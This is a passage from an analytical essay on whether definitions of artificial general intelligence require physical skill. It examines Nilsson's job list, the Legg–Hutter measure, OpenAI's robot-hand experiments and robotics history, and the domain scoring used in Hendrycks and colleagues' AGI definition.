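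### Nilsson's jobs

Nils Nilsson's employment test, published in 2005, the same year as Goertzel and Pennachin's book, is much clearer about physical work. Nilsson argues, in a passage quoted by Adams and colleagues, that real human-level AI would make it possible to automate "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay". OpenAI's Charter used a similar standard in 2018.

Nilsson was still using the test in April 2008, when he showed a list of 22 jobs in a lecture and asked whether machines could do them. He took the jobs from America's Job Bank, a catalogue of more than 1,500. They can be sorted roughly by what the work involves:

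| Main content of the job | Jobs on Nilsson's list |
|---|---|
| Handling objects or caring for people's bodies | Maid and housekeeping cleaner; roofer's helper; farm, greenhouse and nursery worker; dishwasher; home health aide; small engine repairer; engine and machine assembler; hand packer and packager |
| A mixture | Receptionist; library assistant; tour guide and escort; security guard; retail salesperson |
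| Information and conversation | Meeting and convention planner; financial examiner; computer programmer; procurement and sales engineer; paralegal; lodging manager; proofreader; geographer; marriage and family counsellor |

Eight of the 22 jobs are mainly physical, and nine are mainly cognitive. A system without a body could therefore do between nine and fourteen of them, or 41 to 64 per cent, depending on how many of the five mixed jobs it could do. A security guard, for example, might watch screens all night or have to walk round the building. Whether the system could do "most" of the jobs depends on how we classify the mixed ones, and on counting every job equally, although far more people work as cleaners than as geographers.

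Nilsson wanted general-purpose, "educable" systems that would start with minimal but extensive built-in abilities and that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs. Building a separate machine for every job would be a way to cheat on the employment test, and he ruled it out as a route to the goal. A dishwashing machine, for example, cleans plates well, but nobody can teach it to pack boxes. Foresight Institute treats the coffee test as a special case of Nilsson's, which makes sense if a robot learned to make coffee the way it would learn other jobs.

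### The Legg–Hutter measure

Nilsson's measure of progress, the fraction of jobs that machines can do, is a simple average. The Spanish computer scientist Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, gives the general form of such averages:

Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)], summed over every μ in M.

Here π is the system, M is a set of problems and μ is one of them. R is the system's result on that problem, and E denotes the expected result, which is needed when chance affects the outcome. The weight p(μ) determines how much the problem counts. In Nilsson's test the problems are jobs, the result is 1 for acceptable work and 0 otherwise, and all the weights are equal. On his list of 22 jobs, failing at dishwashing would lower a system's score by 1/22 of the maximum. Hernández-Orallo also describes a worst-case score, equal to the system's lowest result on any problem. Failing at dishwashing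 would reduce that score to zero.

In 2007 Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of this general kind for any agent whatsoever. Instead of choosing a list of jobs, they included every computable environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E.

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, represented as a rule that selects an action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
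- μ is an environment, a program that responds to the agent's actions.
- E is now the set of all computable environments whose total reward stays within a fixed limit.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
- Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score for intelligence.

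The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the environment uses that action to produce the next observation and reward. An agent does well by learning what earns reward. It cannot prepare for one particular environment, because the score covers all environments.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. If the shortest programs for two environments are 5 and 10 bits long, their weights are 1/32 and 1/1,024. Suppose agent A has an expected reward of 1 in the simpler environment and 0.5 in the other, while agent B has the reverse. These two environments add about 0.032 to A's score and about 0.017 to B's.

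Some weighting is necessary. According to the "no free lunch" theorems, which Hernández-Orallo discusses, all methods do equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally, because each method's gains on some problems are offset by losses on others. He considers equal weighting unrealistic, because the problems we meet come from physical laws and living creatures, not from random strings of bits. Giving simple environments more weight makes it possible for one agent to be better than another overall.

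The Legg–Hutter formula does not mention a body because the agent and environment exchange only information. In a simulated kitchen, the observations might be camera images and the actions commands to motors. The weight of the arm and the slipperiness of the cup would be part of the environment, μ. An agent that poured badly would collect less reward, so the measure includes the control side of physical skill. But it contains no physical tasks in the strict sense, since nothing outside the computation has to move.

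A realistic kitchen would also have very little weight. If its shortest program were 1,000 bits long, which is almost certainly a large underestimate, its weight would be about 10⁻³⁰¹. An agent could perform very badly in that kitchen without any noticeable effect on its score. A realistic conversation with a person would need a long program too, so this is not a bias against robots.

This is the main weakness of the measure as a definition of *human-level* intelligence. Adams and colleagues point out that human intelligence is neither completely general nor as specialised as existing software. It is suited to the kinds of environment in which it develops, and how to specify those environments mathematically is largely unsolved. In practice, researchers can also only approximate an agent's score, because no program can calculate K for every environment.

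### The 2012 roadmap

Adams and colleagues, who included Goertzel, assumed that intelligence in those human environments involved a body. Their roadmap describes its goal in terms of cognitive and intellectual abilities, but it also lists fourteen areas of competence that they associate with human-level general intelligence. One is "actuation", which includes physical skills, tool use and navigation. Another includes building things from objects, and a third, perception, includes touch, taste and smell. They call the list intuitive and incomplete, so it isn't a definition, but it suggests that they considered physical skill relevant.

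Adams and colleagues made the list broad because researchers who choose a testing environment first tend to choose tasks that suit its limitations. A group that tests its system by typing, for example, will probably end up with tasks that require only typing. They recommended deciding which abilities mattered before choosing the environment.

The roadmap borrowed its stages from the psychologist Jean Piaget's account of child development. Children learn to reach, grasp, crawl and walk in their first two years, and begin to reason about hypothetical events only in adolescence. A machine that developed in the same order would have to start with the skills Moravec thought were hardest for machines. Adams and colleagues decided not to require this order because they wanted the roadmap to be useful to researchers with different starting points. Those in developmental robotics often began with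 perception and movement, while those who favoured logic began with language and inference.

Its seven scenarios for testing AGI therefore differ in how much physical skill they require. Besides the coffee test, they include:

- **A preschool.** A robot, or a character in a virtual world, plays with blocks, handles objects of different shapes, kicks and throws balls, and talks with people sitting in a circle. The aim is to show thinking similar to a young child's, not to imitate a child exactly.
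- **Video games.** The system receives only the pictures and sound and can only operate the controller. It has to learn games that its developers have never seen, with the score serving as pleasure or pain.
- **Reading.** The system works through the school reading curriculum, beginning with picture books, and takes the same assessments as children. It does not need a body of any kind.

Adams and colleagues described the video games as a form of embodiment, although all the movement is on a screen. They thought a real robot would add significant value to the preschool, but that much could be achieved in a virtual preschool.

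They also complained that almost every AI project with a robot had used a different one, so other researchers could not repeat the experiments or compare the results. Some leagues of RoboCup, a robot football competition, solved this problem by giving every team the same commercial robot and letting them change only the software. But football was too narrow a task to test general intelligence. Anyone with a computer can run the same video game, which is a reason to leave robots out of a test even if they work well.

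### Hernández-Orallo on control and strength

In *AI Evaluation*, which began as a lecture at a Spanish summer school in September 2014, Hernández-Orallo gave a different reason for concentrating on cognitive abilities. He acknowledged that some applications, especially in robotics, need physical abilities, but in his view AI is concerned with "how the sensors and actuators are controlled", not with their strength or energy consumption. Actuators are parts that produce movement, such as motors.

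Hernández-Orallo's distinction still leaves some of a robot's physical performance within AI. If a robot drops a cup because it closed its fingers too late, the fault is one of control and belongs to AI, but if its motor was too weak, the fault is not in its AI. He defines a cognitive ability as one that helps an individual do well in a range of information-processing tasks, and elsewhere he includes "motion abilities" among those that pets, assistants and other general-purpose machines would need. His distinction is therefore closer to Gubrud's than to a rule that ignores everything a robot does.

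His main concern was the difference between a task and an ability, rather than between mental and physical tasks. Engineers can build a system for a task without giving it any ability it could use on other tasks. With enough specialised programs, they can build a system that identifies the problem it faces and runs the right program for it, a trick he calls the "big switch".

Tests without physical tasks are just as vulnerable to this trick. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe wrote a program of fewer than 1,000 lines that took twelve IQ tests and averaged 96, close to the human average of 100. They had written it for types of question they had already seen, and they said it was not intelligent. Leaving out physical tasks makes a test easier to run without making it a better measure of generality.

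### Rescue robots

*AI Evaluation* includes a competition for rescue robots in its list of AI benchmarks. The best-known competition of this kind, the DARPA Robotics Challenge, held its finals in 2015. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, had teams send robots through a mock disaster site, where the robots had to drive a vehicle, open a door, turn a valve, cut through a wall, get past rubble, and climb stairs. Human operators directed the robots remotely, but DARPA deliberately disrupted communications, so the robots had to do some of the work on their own. Many robots fell over, and only a few teams completed the course. The winning robot, from the South Korean institute KAIST, could kneel and roll on wheels, so it had to walk less.

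A person can open a door without thinking about balance, but at the finals some of the most advanced robots in the world fell over even with teams of engineers supervising them. Under Hernández-Orallo's argument, these falls would not justify removing physical tasks from the definition of AGI. He considered control part of AI, and a robot that falls because it shifts its weight badly has failed at control.

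The finals came too late to influence the original versions of these definitions, but robots had already been struggling for decades. Neither Gubrud nor Nilsson gave such struggles as a reason to limit AGI to cognitive tasks, and Nilsson kept roofers' helpers and dishwashers on his list. Hernández-Orallo revised his text in 2016, after the finals, and still based his restriction on what AI is about, not on what robots had failed to do. Adams and colleagues came closest to the reason that Mitchell's account needs when they allowed a workaround for vision and fine motor control, but they allowed it only for interim experiments.

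## OpenAI's definition and its robotics programme, 2015–2026

OpenAI published its definition of AGI while it was training robots, and closed its robotics team a few years later. Its history is therefore a good case for checking whether difficulties with robotics led a developer to narrow its definition.

OpenAI planned to work on robots from its founding in 2015. In OpenAI (2016), Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman, Sam Altman and Elon Musk listed four technical goals, the second of which was "Build a household robot". They meant to buy an ordinary robot and teach it basic housework. They thought learning algorithms could become reliable enough for a general-purpose robot, and valued robotics as a testbed for other problems in AI. To measure progress, they proposed testing how well an agent achieved its user's goal across many environments, including games, robotics and language tasks. This resembles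 the Legg–Hutter measure, but uses a short list of environments instead of every computable one.

The Charter followed in April 2018, and The Next Web reported on it that month in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018). OpenAI's definition requires AGI to "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". On a plain reading this includes manual work, because no word such as "cognitive" or "digital" limits the kind of work. OpenAI also describes the Charter as the product of two years of refining its strategy, and a household robot was one of its goals during those years, so it is unlikely that the company simply forgot about physical tasks.

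OpenAI has also described AGI more loosely, in *Our vision for the future of AGI*, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". This phrase doesn't mention work and sounds more like a description of mental ability.

### Turning a block

A few months after the Charter, *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) described a robot hand that could turn a block to a requested orientation without dropping it. The hand, made by the Shadow Robot Company, had five fingers and 24 degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving. It had been on sale since 2005, but few people used it because it was hard to control.

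The OpenAI team used reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error. The policy was a neural network that chose new joint positions about 12 times a second. If a movement turned the block from 90 degrees away from its target to 80, the policy received a reward proportional to the 10-degree improvement. It received 5 extra points for reaching the target and lost 20 for dropping the block. Training made the movements that led to higher rewards more likely.

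This takes far more practice than a real hand can withstand, so OpenAI trained the policy in simulation. The simulation matched the real hand only roughly. For example, it treated the fingers and block as perfectly rigid, and it moved the joints directly, whereas the real hand pulls them with tendons. Training a policy in simulation and then running it on a real robot is called sim-to-real transfer, and the usual difficulty is that a policy that relies on such inaccuracies will fail on the real robot.

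Andrychowicz and colleagues dealt with this through domain randomisation, training the policy in many versions of the simulation. They varied the masses of the block and the hand's parts between half and one and a half times their normal values, and friction by 30 per cent in either direction. They also varied gravity, delayed some commands and gave the block small random pushes. A policy that works in all these versions is more likely to work in reality, even if none of them matches it exactly.

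The policy also had a memory, which let it adapt to the version of the simulation it was in. After it had handled a simulated block for five seconds, the contents of its memory were enough to tell, in 80 per cent of cases, whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

The policy needed about 3 years of simulated experience to learn the task in a single fixed simulation, and about 100 years to do equally well when everything was randomised. Hundreds of computers working in parallel generated the 100 years of experience in about 50 hours.

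In the tests, the hand received a new target each time it reached the previous one. A trial ended when the hand dropped the object, spent 80 seconds on one target or reached 50 targets.

| Test | Median targets reached |
|---|---|
| Simulated hand, all randomisation | 50 |
| Real hand, all randomisation | 13 |
| Real hand, trained without randomised physics | 2 |
| Real hand, trained without any randomisation | 0 |
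| Real hand, policy without memory | 3.5 |
| Real hand, cameras in place of markers on the block | 11.5 |
| Real hand, eight-sided prism in place of the block | 5 |

Each result for the real hand comes from only ten trials, and those behind the median of 13 ranged from 1 to 50 targets. Even so, the difference between 13 and 0 is good evidence that randomisation mattered, because the team alternated between the policies on the same robot.

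The skill was also narrow. The policy needed further training for the prism and could rotate a ball only a few times. Part of the trouble was the hand, which often broke. When the team locked the wrist joint that carried the greatest load, the median for the block rose to 28.5. The policy didn't use the hand's touch sensors because their readings would have been difficult to simulate.

### The Rubik's cube

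The next task was harder because the object had moving parts. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) used the same kind of hand to solve the puzzle. The Kociemba solver, an ordinary program rather than a neural network, calculated the sequence of moves. The policy then received one instruction at a time, either to turn the top face by 90 degrees or to flip the whole cube so that another face was on top.

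The policy learned to move the robot hand's fingers to carry out each instruction without dropping the cube. A second neural network learned to estimate the cube's position and orientation from three cameras. The paper explicitly describes the problem as one of sensing and control, "*not* finding the solution sequence". A conventional program chose the moves, so the achievement was almost entirely one of physical skill. Deep Blue, by contrast, chose its own chess moves but needed a person to make them.

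In 2018 the team had set the ranges of the randomisation by hand. For the cube they automated this with a method they called automatic domain randomisation:

1. Training starts with one simulation, matched as closely as possible to measurements of the real hand.
2. The program picks one property, such as friction, and sets it to the upper or lower limit of its current range.
3. It tests the policy there, with the other properties varying as usual.
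4. After enough tests, it widens the range if the policy has done well and narrows it if the policy has done badly.
5. Training continues on the new ranges, and the cycle repeats.

The policy thus gets harder practice only when it is ready. By the end of training, gravity in the simulation ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (on Earth it is about 9.8), and the heaviest cube weighed more than four times as much as the lightest. Akkaya and colleagues summarised the breadth of the ranges in one number:

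H = (1/d) · Σ ln(upper limit − lower limit), summed over all d properties.

Doubling the width of every range adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to H.

A comparison on the older block task gives the clearest evidence that automatic widening helped. Two policies were trained for the same time on the same amount of hardware. The one with automatic ranges reached a median of 11.5 targets on the real hand, against 1 for the one with manual ranges. When the team reran the 2018 policy, its median had fallen from 13 to 2, presumably because they had since altered the hand and the simulation. A policy that transfers from simulation to one robot may therefore work poorly on a slightly different one.

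Training for the cube lasted several months and used about 13,000 years of simulated experience. In each test the hand started with a solved cube and applied a fixed scramble of 26 quarter-turns, which is as difficult for the fingers as undoing it. Very few positions of the cube need that many turns, so this was close to the worst case. The team also recorded whether the hand got at least halfway, equivalent to solving a cube that needs 15 quarter-turns.

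| Training | How the system knew the angles of the faces | 15 turns | 26 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual ranges, about two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, about two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, months | Sensors inside the cube | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic ranges, months, best policy | Sensors inside the cube | 60% | 20% |
| The same best policy | Cameras only | 20% | 0% |

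Each row covers ten trials, so 20 per cent means two successes. The two policies trained for months had almost the same breadth of randomisation (H was 0.467 and 0.479, so the better policy's ranges were only about 1 per cent wider). That difference can hardly explain why the better policy did twice as well. Longer training or luck may explain it.

The best result also depended on a cube that measured the angles of its own faces. With cameras alone, the hand never solved a full scramble, even though the cube in that test had a corner cut out of each centre sticker to make the angles easier to see.

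Individual movements were fairly reliable despite the low success rates. The full scramble took 43 steps, made up of 26 turns and 17 flips. If each step had the same independent chance of success, a rate of about 96 per cent per step would give roughly 20 per cent for the whole sequence (0.963⁴³). The policy could also recover from some mistakes, such as turning the wrong face, which it usually turned back. It still made several turns and flips when the researchers put a rubber glove on the hand, tied its fingers together or prodded the hand with a toy giraffe, although they did not measure success rates for these conditions.

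This was remarkable dexterity for 2019, but housework requires much more. The hand stayed inside a cage of cameras and handled one object that a person had placed in its palm. A robot on the coffee errand would first have to find the cup and pick it up.

### Closing the team

In June 2021, Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI who led its robotics work, revealed on the Gradient Dissent podcast episode *What could make AI conscious?* that he had disbanded the team. The company then told VentureBeat (*OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*) that it had made the decision in October 2020, about a year after the Rubik's cube paper, because other approaches, such as reinforcement learning with human feedback, produced faster progress.

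Zaremba gave a lack of data as the main reason. The team had hoped to get very far with reinforcement learning and data that the robots generated themselves. Language models such as GPT-3 had learned a great deal by predicting the next word in huge amounts of existing text, a stage called pre-training. He told Gradient Dissent that pre-training supplied "100X cheaper IQ points", and robotics had no comparable store of data.

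Zaremba saw two ways forward for robots. Someone might find a natural way to collect a lot of data, or researchers might build video models as powerful as the text models of the time. But video needs far more computing power than text, and the resulting models might be too large to control a robot in real time. He preferred fields with one or two unsolved problems to a field with several.

VentureBeat also suggested a commercial motive. Robotics is expensive, Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI, and GPT-3 already had customers. This is plausible, but neither Zaremba nor the company, in its statement, gave it as a reason.

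OpenAI closed its robotics team because it expected to reach AGI faster by another route. Zaremba said he still believed "quite strongly" in the team's approach and that a robotics company would have continued with it. Later research supports him to some extent. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, traces a line of work on turning objects in the hand back to OpenAI's experiments, and reports that reinforcement learning in simulation is still the main method for it.

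This matches Mitchell's account in one respect, since difficulty with robots did lead an AI company away from physical tasks. But OpenAI changed its research without rewriting the Charter when it closed the robotics team, and Zaremba did not say that AGI could do without physical skill. When the interviewer asked whether robotics might be the last problem solved on the path to AGI, he described what would make robotics solvable.

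### DeepMind's footnote

Morris and colleagues nevertheless treat the 2021 closure of OpenAI's robotics division as evidence about the company's definition of AGI. In a footnote, they concede that "economically valuable work" might imply robotics, but say the closure suggests "this is not their intended interpretation".

The inference has some support. A company that believed AGI had to cook and clean would have a reason to keep working on robots, and Zaremba defended the closure as the best choice for a company aiming for AGI. The phrase "generally smarter than humans" also supports the inference.

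But the closure came more than two years after the Charter, so it is poor evidence of what OpenAI meant in 2018, when it was training the robot hand. A company can also stop working on part of a goal without abandoning that part. Zaremba's reasons are consistent with this, because data and the cost of computing affect the order in which a company tackles problems, whatever its definition of success. The footnote shows at most that OpenAI thought it could leave robots for later.

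OpenAI's later actions weaken the inference further. The Robot Report reported that the company was restarting its robotics research group after a three-year break. In October 2026, Altman said that OpenAI was building a humanoid robot and that its "brain" was harder to create than its body (Parvez, 2026, *OpenAI is building a humanoid robot*). WAM's *OpenAI plans to develop AI-powered humanoid robots* (2026) reported that the company wanted to build general-purpose robots and, eventually, personal robots to help people in their daily lives. OpenAI was hiring specialists in motion control but had not disclosed a final design or a list of tasks.

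These are plans, and OpenAI's existing models are still poor at housework. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first in a simulated test in November 2026, but that no model got any laundry into the washing machine. Still, the aim is much the same as that of the 2016 household robot project. The Charter's wording stayed the same from the closing of the robotics team to its restart, so if the closing showed that the Charter excluded physical work, the restart should show that it includes it. OpenAI published new principles in 2026, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes as less concerned with AGI than the Charter, but they change the emphasis without drawing a new boundary between mental and manual work.

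### Karpathy's recollection

Andrej Karpathy, a founder of OpenAI who took part in the discussions that led to the company, gives better evidence of what its founders meant by AGI. In an October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he said that when OpenAI started, AGI meant a system that could do "any economically valuable task at human performance or better". He said he had kept to that definition ever since, while other people made up new ones.

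Karpathy then said that people usually narrow the definition by first leaving out everything physical. He called this "a pretty major concession compared to the original definition", which he now gave as any task a human can do. He added, "I can lift things, etc. AI can't do that, obviously, but we'll take it."

This supports Mitchell more directly than anything in the Charter or the closure. Karpathy describes a narrower definition replacing a broad one, with AI's inability to do physical tasks as the background to the change. But he was recalling conversations from about ten years earlier, and his wording is inconsistent. "Any economically valuable task" leaves out unpaid chores, "any task a human can do" includes them, and the Charter requires only "most" paid work. All three include physical work, so the inconsistency has little effect on his main point. More seriously, he attributes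 the concession to "people" in general, without naming anyone who made it or claiming that OpenAI did.

Karpathy's work at OpenAI is another reason to distrust the footnote's reasoning. He was suspicious of the company's emphasis on games and wanted an agent that did work more like an accountant's, so he worked on one that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. He later judged the project far too early, because the agent needed a language model to build on. Someone who inferred his definition of AGI from this project would have concluded that it meant computer work, which is the opposite of what he says he believed.

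Karpathy also guessed how much of the economy is left once physical work is excluded. He admitted that he didn't know the numbers, but put knowledge work that someone could do from home at "about 10% to 20%", which would still be worth a few trillion dollars in the United States alone. If that is roughly right, a system that did all of this work and nothing else would fall far short of "most economically valuable work". The estimate leaves out cognitive work that people have to do in person, such as much of a mediator's job, so it doesn't prove that the Charter requires robots. But a system without a body could qualify only if knowledge work and these in-person cognitive tasks together made up more than half of the total, several times Karpathy's figure for work from home.

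## Definitions that exclude physical tasks, 2023–2026

Karpathy said, without naming anyone, that people usually narrow AGI by leaving out everything physical. Between 2023 and 2026, several researchers and commentators explicitly excluded physical tasks and gave reasons. Some mentioned the slow progress of robots, as we would expect from Mitchell's account in Scientific American. Others argued that the state of robotics is irrelevant because AGI is about the mind.

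### Physical skill as an optional extra

In "Levels of AGI", Morris and colleagues examined nine definitions of AGI and similar concepts and drew six principles from them. The third is to focus on cognitive tasks and not on physical ones. They observe that most definitions already do this, and that the physical capabilities of AI systems "seem to be lagging behind non-physical capabilities". They suggest that the ability to do physical tasks makes a system more general but should not be "a necessary prerequisite to achieving AGI".

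The remark about lagging robots comes close to supporting Mitchell's causal claim. But Morris and colleagues never write that physical tasks should be optional because robots lag, and they give at least as much prominence to how other definitions treat such tasks. In their sample, the only proposal they clearly identify as requiring a robot is by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whose five tests of AGI include working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. They could therefore have based the same recommendation on convention alone.

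Morris and colleagues also allow that a system might need a body to acquire some kinds of knowledge about the world. If so, developers might have to build robots on the way to AGI, although the finished system could still qualify without doing any physical task. They do require metacognitive abilities, such as learning new tasks and knowing when to ask for help.

The levels combine performance with generality. A "Competent AGI" does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the median skilled adult. An "Expert AGI" reaches the 90th percentile, an "Exceptional AGI" the 99th, and a superintelligence outperforms everyone. The comparison is only with people who have the relevant skill, so a system's written English is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT one level below Competent.

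"Levels of AGI" sorts systems into narrow and general ones, and defines general systems as those that cover a wide range of non-physical tasks. Its grid therefore has no way to record the generality that physical skill is supposed to add. A Competent AGI would keep that rating if its developers connected it to a robot that can cook. A robot that did every household chore would not count as general unless it could also do a wide range of non-physical tasks.

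The fifth principle fits awkwardly with the third. Morris and colleagues want tests to consist of tasks that people value, and they warn that easily automated measures may miss the skills people want from an AGI. Most people value a cooked meal or help getting an elderly parent out of bed, but the third principle excludes such physical tasks.

### Patel's two thresholds

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Karpathy, gave the slowness of robotics as his reason much more directly. He discussed competing definitions of AGI in *Dwarkesh and Noah Smith on AGI and the Economy* (Torenberg, Smith and Patel, 2025), a podcast episode posted that August. According to the transcript in CEOInterviews' *Dwarkesh Patel on AGI definition*, his "ultimate definition" is a system that can do almost any job, "say like 98% of jobs", at least as well, as fast and as cheaply as a person.

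For near-term debates he often prefers a second threshold, the automation of 95 per cent of white-collar work. He said there is a clear path to this, whereas robotics is slower and has a long tail of physical tasks. A long tail is many tasks that each come up rarely, such as freeing a jammed drawer or catching a cup as it tips.

The two thresholds differ widely when applied to Nilsson's list of 22 jobs. Patel's ultimate definition, with its threshold of 98 per cent, would require all 22, including roofer's helper, because a system that failed at only one would do 95.5 per cent of them. If white-collar work means the nine jobs that involve mainly information and conversation, the second threshold would require only those nine.

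Patel clearly set physical work aside because of the trouble with robots. He kept the broad definition and offered the narrow one for a particular kind of debate, so he did not claim that physical work had never belonged to AGI. His remark came two years after "Levels of AGI" and many years after the first cognitive-only definitions, so it can't explain either.

### Ten domains from human intelligence tests

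Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI whose cognitive abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of "a well-educated adult". They leave out motor skills and the sense of touch because their subject is "the capabilities of the mind rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors".

Marcus, whose earlier tests for AGI included cooking, is one of the paper's 33 co-authors. The paper's definition doesn't require cooking. This doesn't prove that he changed his mind, since co-authors of a long paper often accept compromises.

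Hendrycks and colleagues used Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory to decide what a mind should be able to do. The theory sorts human abilities into broad and narrow ones based on test results. Psychologists developed it with factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. If people who are good at continuing a number series are usually also good at continuing a pattern of shapes, a single underlying ability may explain both results. Kevin McGrew, one of the theory's main developers, is another co-author.

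The scoring works as follows:

1. The definition has ten domains derived from CHC broad abilities. Each contributes up to 10 percentage points.
2. Each domain consists of narrower abilities with their own weights. Mathematics, for example, gives 2 points each to arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus.
3. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks for each ability and sometimes set a numerical standard. To earn the points for transcribing clear speech, a system must get fewer than 5.83 per cent of the words wrong, which is the human level.
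4. A person tries the tasks on the system and awards the points. The test is not a fixed set of questions that a computer marks, so two careful graders may disagree.
5. The points add up to an "AGI Score", and 100 per cent means AGI.

Hendrycks and colleagues scored two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Domain (maximum 10 points) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
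| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights are a choice. The rise from 27 to 57 per cent is weak evidence of when a model might reach 100, because the remaining points may be much harder to gain. GPT-5 gained 13 of its 30 extra points in mathematics and reasoning and none in the storage of long-term memories, where both models scored zero.

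The figure of 57 per cent describes GPT-5, a model from 2025, not the best systems of late 2026. In August 2026 the definition's website, by Hendrycks and colleagues, still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, although OpenAI had released newer models. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) also used GPT-5's domain scores to represent frontier AI in September of that year.

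### The missing abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues could have included physical abilities and still followed CHC theory. The theory's longer lists of broad abilities include tactile (touch), kinesthetic (awareness of one's own movement), olfactory (smell) and psychomotor (bodily coordination) abilities, as well as psychomotor speed. Researchers have treated several of these as tentative, because psychologists have tested them less than reasoning or vocabulary. Hendrycks and colleagues have no domain for any of the five, though their speed tests overlap slightly with psychomotor speed. They mention kinesthetic abilities only as part of a rival theory, Howard Gardner's multiple intelligences.

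The distinction between the mind and its actuators or sensors justifies some of these omissions better than others. It justifies not penalising an AI for having a weak motor. But a concert pianist and a beginner may have equally strong fingers and differ largely in how well they control them. If the policy that commands a robot's arm is part of its mind, a test of the mind should include how well it controls the arm. Hernández-Orallo likewise separated control from the hardware being controlled.

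The treatment of the senses is also uneven, because sight and hearing each have their own domain and touch does not. Sight and hearing depend on sensors too, but their tests measure what a system can work out from an image or a sound. A test of touch could likewise measure interpretation rather than sensor quality, by giving a system the readings from a robot's fingertip and having it identify the object as a key or a coin.

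Several tests on the list are about the physical world but don't require the system to act in it. In one, the system must say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete, and in another, whether the refrigerator is on the left or the right of someone facing the kitchen window. In a test of "embodied reasoning", it sees coloured paths drawn over a picture of a suitcase and must choose the one the zip should follow. A system that passed these tests would know much of what the coffee errand requires, but it would not have shown that it could carry out the errand.

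### Moving a pointer

One test does measure movement. "Pointer fluency", worth 1 point in the speed domain, measures how quickly and accurately a system moves a computer mouse. The examples include drawing as many rough circles as possible in 30 seconds, sketching the outline of a *Tyrannosaurus rex*, and closing browser tabs one at a time by clicking their crosses. To earn the point, a system must do at least as well as the average well-educated adult. Neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5 earned it.

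Using a mouse is partly a physical skill in people, and Hendrycks and colleagues connect it with a narrow CHC ability called movement time. They don't assume that AGI must have a body, so an AI may use a virtual mouse, just as it writes with virtual keys. It then doesn't need a hand or have to deal with the friction of a desk, but it still has to move the pointer to a target quickly and stop in the right place.

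Because only a score of 100 per cent counts as AGI, a system that failed only this test would not strictly be AGI. The definition therefore requires a small amount of movement control, but only of objects on a screen. A robot arm in a simulator would be just as virtual as the mouse, so the lack of a real body cannot be the reason for including the mouse and excluding the arm.

### Adding physical domains to the score

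A simple calculation shows how much the score depends on the choice of domains. Suppose we add k physical domains, give every domain the same weight, and assume that the system scores zero on all the new ones. An old score S then becomes

S × 10 / (10 + k).

With one added domain, GPT-5's score would fall to 57 × 10/11, or 51.8 per cent. The third column of results below is for a hypothetical system that scores 90 per cent on each of the original ten domains.

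| Physical domains added, each with a score of zero | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Imaginary system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 57.0% | 90.0% |
| One | 24.5% | 51.8% | 81.8% |
| Three | 20.8% | 43.8% | 69.2% |
| Six | 16.9% | 35.6% | 56.3% |

GPT-5's score drops by about 5 points with one physical domain, which still makes it look more than halfway to AGI, and by more than 21 points with six. The model is the same in every row, but the number of domains acts as a weight, so someone could lower the score as far as they liked by splitting touch and movement into many domains.

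The zeros are assumed rather than measured. A language model can't pick up a cup without a robot, but GPT-6 Astra's success at putting a block in a bowl suggests that a model controlling a robot might earn some points. Its score would then depend partly on which robot the testers supplied, and Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to avoid that kind of interference from hardware.

### Why the averaging rule matters

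An ordinary average can stay high even when a system completely lacks one ability. The imaginary system scores zero in the physical domain but still averages 81.8 per cent because its other ten scores are high. Hendrycks and colleagues warn of the same problem in their own list, where a system could total 90 per cent with a zero for storing long-term memories, which would be a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

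Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes changing the average itself. He uses the family of generalised means, which combine n scores s₁ to sₙ as

AGIₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

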